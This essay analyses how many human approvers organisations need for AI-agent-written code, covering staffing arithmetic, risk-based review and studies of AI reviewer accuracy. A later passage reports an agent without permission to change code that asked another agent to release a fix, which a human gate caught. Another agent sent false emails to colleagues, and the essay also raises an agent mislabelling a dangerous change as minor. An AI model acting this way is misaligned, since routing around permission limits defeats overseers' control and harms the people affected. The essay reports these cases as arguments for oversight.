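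An organization that measures how its approvers work now could make the finance office's mistake. If Ada rushes through each approval in ten minutes because her queue is too long, the organization will enter ten minutes in the formula as the time a review requires. With that figure, the large company would calculate that it needs nine posts instead of 15. An organization should time some reviews when nobody is in a hurry, and plant faults to check that the reviewers catch enough of them.

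### Covering several areas

Suppose a company has four areas (billing, payments, the website and logins) and each produces four changes a day. By the same calculation as for the small company, each area needs five approvers. That makes 20 people if each covers only one area, but ten are enough if each covers two. These ten would have time for the work, because the total workload occupies only 4.4 people at once.

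Research on call centers suggests that two areas per person may be enough. *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing* found in simulations that agents with two well-chosen skills each performed almost as well as agents who had every skill. The simulations assumed that a call takes equally long whoever answers it, but the time needed to review code probably depends on the reviewer.

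Ryu and Jiang (2019), in *Nurse Staffing under Absenteeism*, simulated a hospital with seven units. Cross-training nurses between two well-chosen pairs of units gave nearly all the benefit of cross-training them between all 21 possible pairs. An arrangement with more pairs cost considerably more to run than the two well-chosen pairs because it mostly linked units with steady demand and few absences. The hospital could also fill any remaining gaps with temporary nurses, but a company can't hire a temporary approver who already understands its billing program.

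It matters how the areas overlap. The simplest arrangement has five people who cover billing and payments and five who cover the website and logins. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, which is about factories, recommends linking everything in a chain instead. For the ten approvers, a chain could look like this:

- three people cover billing and payments
- two cover payments and the website
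- three cover the website and logins
- two cover logins and billing

Each area still has five approvers, but the chain can absorb a larger surge. Suppose billing produces 20 changes a day and everyone is at work. In the simple arrangement, the five people who cover billing and payments have 450 minutes of reviewing time for 480 minutes of work. In the chain, the five people who know billing can spend all their reviewing time on it, because the other five can handle everything else.

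When people leave, the chain spreads out shortages but doesn't prevent them. If two of the ten leave at random, the chance that two areas both drop to three approvers is 44% in the simple arrangement and 18% in the chain. The chain also has a 53% chance that exactly one area drops to three. Either arrangement passes the final check after a single departure, since each affected area still has four people. With 20 specialists, one person's absence or departure would affect only one area.

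People who cover two areas also know each one somewhat less well. With the workload shared equally, each of the ten people reviews as many billing changes as a billing specialist would, but spends twice as much time reviewing overall. That leaves them less time to write code, and they have to divide that time between two areas. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes familiarity with the code as one of the strongest predictors of how many defects a reviewer finds. *A Matter of Balance*, a study of 88 people who did 5,711 software maintenance tasks, found that specializing made people more productive and that too much variety could hinder their learning.

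Successors would also take longer to train. If a new hire needed nine months to learn one area and six more to learn the next, an area that people always learned last would have four qualified approvers about 76% of the time instead of 89%. Sharing people between areas with similar code would shorten the training. Ben could probably learn payments faster than logins, because he already knows how the company's invoices work.

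The final check can also fail at a company with enough approvers overall. If only two of the large company's 13 approvers understand logins, losing either one would leave nobody to approve the other's changes. The company can fix that by teaching logins to someone it already employs rather than adding a sixteenth post.

### Bursts of work, uneven skill and dependence

The calculation uses an average number of changes per day. The large company's nine people can handle ordinary variation because they could approve 40 changes a day if they used all their reviewing time. But if agents submitted 60 changes a day for a week, about 100 would be left over, and the reviewers would need about two more weeks at full capacity to clear them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research in which reviewers who were too busy but couldn't decline a request approved changes without proper scrutiny.

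The company could instead plan for busy days, as the FAA does. If a busy day brings 45 changes, the company needs 13 people present and about 20 posts. Its approvers could use the quieter days for training. Or it could bring in extra people only when they are needed. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (2026) models a service that sets its regular staffing in advance and adds more expensive staff once it knows how busy a shift will be. The model assumes the extra staff are as fast and as good as the regular ones, so for approvals they would have to be colleagues who were already qualified.

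Absences may also depend on workload. *Nursevendor Problem*, a study of a large hospital's emergency department, found absence rates consistent with nurses avoiding shifts they expected to be busy. Ryu and Jiang cite other research that found no significant link between absence and staffing levels. If approvers behave like the emergency department nurses, a short roster will have lower availability than the calculation assumes.

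Absence rates also differ between approvers. *Nurse Absenteeism and Staffing Strategies for Hospital Inpatient Units* stresses how much they vary between individuals. This variation does little harm if the average stays the same. A team of four in which two people are available on 95% of days and two on 75% has its quorum of two on 99.3% of days, slightly more than if all four were available on 85%. The variation becomes a problem when the people who are often away all cover the same area.

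Differences in skill are harder to handle. The National Academies recommend counting controllers who are still in training as fractions, based on how much traffic they handle compared with fully certified colleagues. The control tower in Austin had the equivalent of 42.0 full-time staff in 2024, who counted as 36.8 certified controllers. A company could count trainees this way when it calculates its reviewing capacity, if it gives them only changes they understand. Trainees shouldn't count toward the quorum, because it has to consist of fully qualified people.

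The calculation also leaves out dependence between approvers, because it counts people and minutes instead of the faults they catch. Replacing one of the large company's 13 approvers with an equally fast outsider wouldn't change the staffing numbers, but the outsider might notice faults that the other 12 would miss.

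## What organizations do when they have too few approvers

Suppose the large company needs nine qualified approvers to review its 30 changes a day, but only six are at work. At the same safe pace, six people can review 21 changes. The company can delay the other nine, borrow people to review them, reduce human review of low-risk changes, or stop requiring human review altogether.

Organizations that put off this choice may end up with less review anyway. *Agentic Code Review* (addyo) cites March 2026 data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. Reviewers couldn't keep up, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review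 capacity their biggest bottleneck, but only 14% said their organization had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

### Making changes wait

The workload formula gives a limit of 21 changes a day, assuming each person can safely spend 72 minutes a day on approvals and each approval takes 20 minutes. If fewer people are present than the quorum requires, the limit is zero, however much time they have.

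It's better to limit how much the agents produce than to let finished work wait for approval. If they kept producing 30 changes a day, about 170 would be waiting after 20 working days, and many would no longer fit the current code. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes this problem on a team at Google. The team split a huge feature into pull requests that depended on one another, and one got stuck waiting for a reviewer in another time zone while colleagues changed the same files. By the end of the week, the main version was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

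The company could stop giving agents new tasks whenever more than a day's worth of changes is waiting for approval. Boonstra's team also set quiet hours for approval requests on evenings and weekends, because people had begun to click "Approve" by reflex.

If the company waits, it loses about 30% of its output, but it can choose which 30%. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to sort through proposed work because engineering time was expensive, and that review is now the only check left. Limiting the agents would bring back that earlier sorting. Urgent security fixes should go first, since delaying them is also a risk.

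### Borrowing approvers

The nine extra changes take 180 minutes a day to review, so three borrowed approvers would be enough if they worked as fast as the regular ones. If they needed twice as long because they didn't know the code well, it would take five. The lending team also has to keep its own quorum.

The best people to borrow are those who recently left the team. Someone who left six months ago still remembers about a third of a file, at the rate of forgetting engineers estimated in the 2022 bus-factor study. An outside specialist can serve as a second approver, but needs to learn the system before serving as the only one.

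Asking colleagues in another time zone to review work can add half a day to each exchange. Boonstra's team avoids 12-hour delays by letting reviewers approve a change on the condition that it passes its tests. This is reasonable if the platform enforces the condition, but the platform at Manji's startup did not.

### Reviewing according to risk

Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes a company that merged about 40 changes a day. The same senior engineers were needed to review typo fixes and changes to the boundary that keeps customers' data apart. Rewind built an AI reviewer that examines every change and is the only reviewer required for a limited set of low-risk ones. This leaves the engineers more time for changes like those to the data boundary, which Rewind thinks more than one senior engineer should review.

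Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. These results are encouraging, but Intercom may have improved its tests or other safeguards at the same time, and Anthropic sells the kind of AI that makes such approvals possible.

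Exempting low-risk changes from human approval saves a smaller share of staff time than the share of changes exempted, because these changes are usually quick to review. Suppose the large company approved 19% of its changes automatically, and those changes would have taken five minutes each to review, compared with an average of 20 minutes across all changes. It would then need eight people present instead of nine. It would need seven if the exempted changes took as long to review as the average change.

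The savings also depend on sorting the changes correctly. An edit to a website's text is harmless unless the same file supplies the tax rates for invoices. The company could list the files that agents may change without human approval and send everything else to a person. An AI classifier could then send a change to a listed file for human approval, but could not exempt changes to other files. These rules also protect against an agent that describes a dangerous change as a small one.

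Anthropic's Claude Code team, which makes the company's coding agent, dropped human review for files where its AI reviewer was catching all the issues. The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, Cat Wu says in the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). After an incident, the team adds the changes that caused it to a set of test cases, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch them.

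A claim that an AI reviewer caught "all the issues" is more reassuring when there were many issues to catch. If the reviewer caught 50 out of 50, its true miss rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). The count also leaves out any issue that both the AI reviewer and the people missed.

SOC 2 doesn't rule out this kind of arrangement, but the company would still have to show its auditor that it followed its own rule. For every change without human approval, it could record why the change counted as low-risk and which tests and AI reviews it passed. The platform should block the merge if any of this is missing, and a person should check some merged changes each week.

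### Checking a sample after release

Suppose the large company releases 30 changes a week without human approval, and a qualified approver later reads six of them, which takes two hours. If 5% of the changes are wrong and the approver notices 70% of faults, the chance of finding at least one fault is 19% in any one week and 94% over 13 weeks. A weekly sample can therefore show within a few months that the company's low-risk group isn't safe, but it misses most individual faults, and customers use the faulty changes in the meantime.

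Clinton reports that Anthropic logs every automatic approval with the reasons for it, and that people review a sample weighted toward risky changes. Reviewers should find more of the serious faults this way than with a purely random sample. But a weighted sample doesn't directly show what share of all changes are wrong, so some of the sample should be random.

New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, posting comments for people to approve. Staff also try to get malicious changes past the AI reviewers. A company could use a similar trial to find out which kinds of change its own AI reviewer handles badly.

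### Compensating controls

Some organizations are too small to divide duties. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, requires agencies where one person performs every role to use "compensating controls", such as more auditing and stricter personnel security.

The guideline recommends separating duties because fraud then takes at least two people and a second person often catches the first one's mistakes. Auditing is a better substitute for the first benefit than for the second. If Ben left and Ada had to approve her own billing changes, Cleo could keep a log that Ada couldn't alter. That would discourage Ada from paying herself, but Cleo still wouldn't recognize a wrong tax calculation. To catch honest mistakes, the team could have an accountant recalculate some invoices by hand each month. The accountant wouldn't need to understand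 the code, but would find mistakes only in the sampled invoices, usually after customers had received them.

### Emergency exceptions

Even the two-person rule for nuclear weapons allows an exception in an emergency that immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon or critical component (quoted in Wellerstein, 2018, *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*). War plan exercises don't qualify. By the same standard, an ongoing leak of customer data might justify releasing a fix with one approver, but a launch date wouldn't.

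NIST is less specific and leaves organizations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person. A company should decide before an emergency whether the rule should apply, because someone repairing a broken service at night will find that hard to judge.

In an emergency, someone can make a change before anyone else has checked it. On the next working day, the usual number of qualified people should review the change as if it were new, and undo it if they would have rejected it. This review also makes it harder for an intruder to get a malicious change through by claiming an emergency.

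A company should also count how often it makes exceptions to its approval rule. If a small company makes four changes a day and its roster of four approvers falls short of a quorum on about three days a year, about 12 changes are affected. If one in ten of those is urgent, the company should need about one exception a year. If it logs ten, either people are using exceptions to save time or the company has fewer qualified approvers than its roster lists.

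### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) said that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers told the company that reviewers were skimming many pull requests. Clinton says Claude now writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases still have strict human approval.

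The Claude Code team goes further and aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverted changes (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). This is a sensible goal, but a rise can be hard to see. If a team normally has three incidents a quarter and reduced review raises the average to 4.5, it still has about a one in three chance of seeing three or fewer the next quarter. The team therefore needs to watch for more than one quarter before cutting review again.

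One team at OpenAI had agents write all the code for an internal product. Lopopolo (2026) says in *Harness engineering* that people may review changes but don't have to, and that agents do almost all the reviewing. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so the team's practice doesn't show how OpenAI handles changes to ChatGPT. According to Tessl, Lopopolo said the team came to trust the agents' code out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and changes started arriving faster than the team could review them.

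Google's public statements, including Pichai's about engineers approving AI-generated code, emphasize the role of people more. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a public policy on AI-written code that requires two committers (developers with approval rights) to review every change. An author who is a committer counts as one of the two. Authors must understand everything they submit and be able to answer questions about it, and those who don't can lose their committer status. If a reviewer comments on an agent's change, the person running the agent has to reply.

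This rule is stronger than GitHub's, which doesn't require the requester to understand the code. Some companies without Google's resources also review everything. In Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*, an engineering director at Airwallex, a payments company, says it requires human review of every change, with no exceptions for agents.

| Organization or team | Changes that need human review | Changes that AI alone can review |
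|---|---|---|
| Chromium | All | None |
| Airwallex | All | None |
| Rewind | All except a limited low-risk set | The low-risk set |
| Anthropic's Claude Code team | Critical changes to the core | Many changes to the outer layers |
| OpenAI team with an internal product | None | All |

### The case against universal human approval

lethain, in *revised rules of engineering leadership*, argues that human review is normally slower and less effective than a good AI review system, and that most parts of a program are fairly safe to change. On this view, organizations should save people for the high-risk parts. The argument is strongest when it compares human approval with everything else a company could do with the same effort.

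People can't read everything that agents can write. Lopopolo's team began with three engineers, who merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines of code. They merged about ten pull requests a day, averaging at least 670 lines each. If reviewing 35 lines takes 20 minutes and the time grows in proportion, the three engineers together would have needed about 67 hours of reviewing a day.

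Reviewers also miss many problems in the work they do read. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers found half of the planted issues, and tired reviewers with a long queue will probably do worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rate of human review fell by 21 percentage points without an obvious drop in quality.

Other safeguards depend less on attention. A company can give a new version to a few customers first and return to the old one automatically if something goes wrong. Lopopolo sums this up as "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Suppose a fault spoils one invoice in 50 and the company sends 100,000 invoices a day. If only 1% of customers get the new version on the first day, about 20 invoices will be wrong. If all customers get it at once, after review by an approver who misses 30% of faults, the first day will bring an average of 600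 wrong invoices per fault, because each missed fault spoils 2,000.

The example works because a spoiled invoice is easy to detect. If the fault undercharged everybody by a cent, the monitoring might miss it, while someone who read the rounding code might catch it. Some damage also cannot be undone. Boonstra had an agent add a button to an application, and the agent then clicked it, sending false emails to fifty colleagues. Reverting to an earlier version could not have recalled those emails.

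A company can use both staged release and human approval, so it has to decide where approval still adds enough to be worth requiring. That depends on how well AI reviewers perform on their own.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test based on 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. AI agents reviewed the changes that had contained or introduced the bugs, without knowing that anything was wrong. People had found half of the bugs before the merge and the other half afterwards.

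The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments and cost $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Newer models will probably do better.

The paper compares this with 50% for human reviewers and 82.1% for people and the agent together. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. The more useful result is that the agent found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

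Suppose a company's approvers catch 70% of faults and these rates hold there. The agent alone would catch 75%, slightly more than the approvers, and both together would catch 89%. Replacing the approvers with the agent instead of using both would therefore raise the missed faults from 11 in 100 to 25. The combined figure assumes that people review as carefully as before, but an AI's comments can draw their attention away from what it missed.

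The same figures imply a dependence of about 14% between the people and the agent, which is THERP's level for moderate dependence. The dependence between the nurses who checked medicines in pairs was up to 49%. An AI reviewer may therefore be a better partner for Ada than another person with the same training.

AI reviewers are much less independent of each other. One model found 57% of the bugs alone. Five independent reviewers with that success rate would find almost 99%, but five combined reviews by the same model found only 62%. Combined reviews by three different models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, found 60%. Part of the shortfall comes from counting only the first five comments, but the main reason is probably that the models miss many of the same bugs. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both said it worked.

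This weakens Clinton's argument that several AI reviewers with narrow tasks don't share blind spots. Yang and colleagues also tried having one agent divide the review among others, which raised the success rate by only about one percentage point. Anthropic's reviewers may do better because they have more information about past incidents, but Clinton estimates that the current system would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

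The agents also did up to 25.5% worse on 800 bugs from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A company's billing program is probably more like the private codebases. Yang and colleagues conclude that only narrow software changes with minor consequences can go without human review. They recommend that companies build the same kind of test from their own past bugs, which would be a good way to decide which files belong in the low-risk group.

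### How often AI reviewers accept wrong code

Finding a bug is easier than deciding whether to merge a change, because a reviewer can mention a fault and still approve. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested that decision in November. Three Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written patches (small changes) for Django, a tool for building websites. The patches had all passed a set of tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based mainly on stricter tests.

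| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |

About one in six of the agents' Django patches is wrong under the stricter tests. If incoming patches are wrong at that rate, review by Opus 5.5 at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those merged from 17% to 9%. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but the model's review is a poor substitute for a qualified approver on code that calculates people's taxes.

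The models may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been right. The request clearly required it for only six. In every setting, the models accepted a smaller share of these clear cases, but six patches are too few for a reliable rate.

The experiment also didn't include human reviewers for comparison. The patches looked right and had passed tests, so people might have accepted many of them too. The experiment is a reason not to rely on an AI reviewer alone, but it can't show how much a human approver would add.

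A second review from the same model may add little. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it never changed its verdict. If a company counted two such reviews as two approvals, they would be close to completely dependent in THERP's terms, although 20 repeats can't rule out occasional changes.

### Accountability and understanding

Approval is meant both to catch faults and to make someone answerable for the result. The Claude Code team's principle is "You land it, you own it", which makes it clear whom to call when a change fails. But someone who never read the change can't explain why it seemed safe, and may have had no real chance to refuse it.

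A human gate can also stop agents that go beyond what their owners intended. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent that had this permission to release a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Separate AI reviewers would have been a weaker safeguard, since the two agents were also supposed to be separate.

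Less human review probably also means less human understanding. In the survey Kerner reports, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of that program and that nobody keeps a complete picture of it in mind. Even before AI, there was often nobody who had a complete picture of a large program. Approvals suffer when nobody understands a particular part well enough to judge a change to it. Lopopolo's team says it doesn't yet know how the design of a program written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

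Risk tiers make it harder to train new approvers, because the low-risk changes that skip human review are the ones a beginner could learn from. The company could have a trainee and a qualified approver separately review the weekly sample of released changes, then compare notes. At six changes a week, a trainee would review about 150 in six months.
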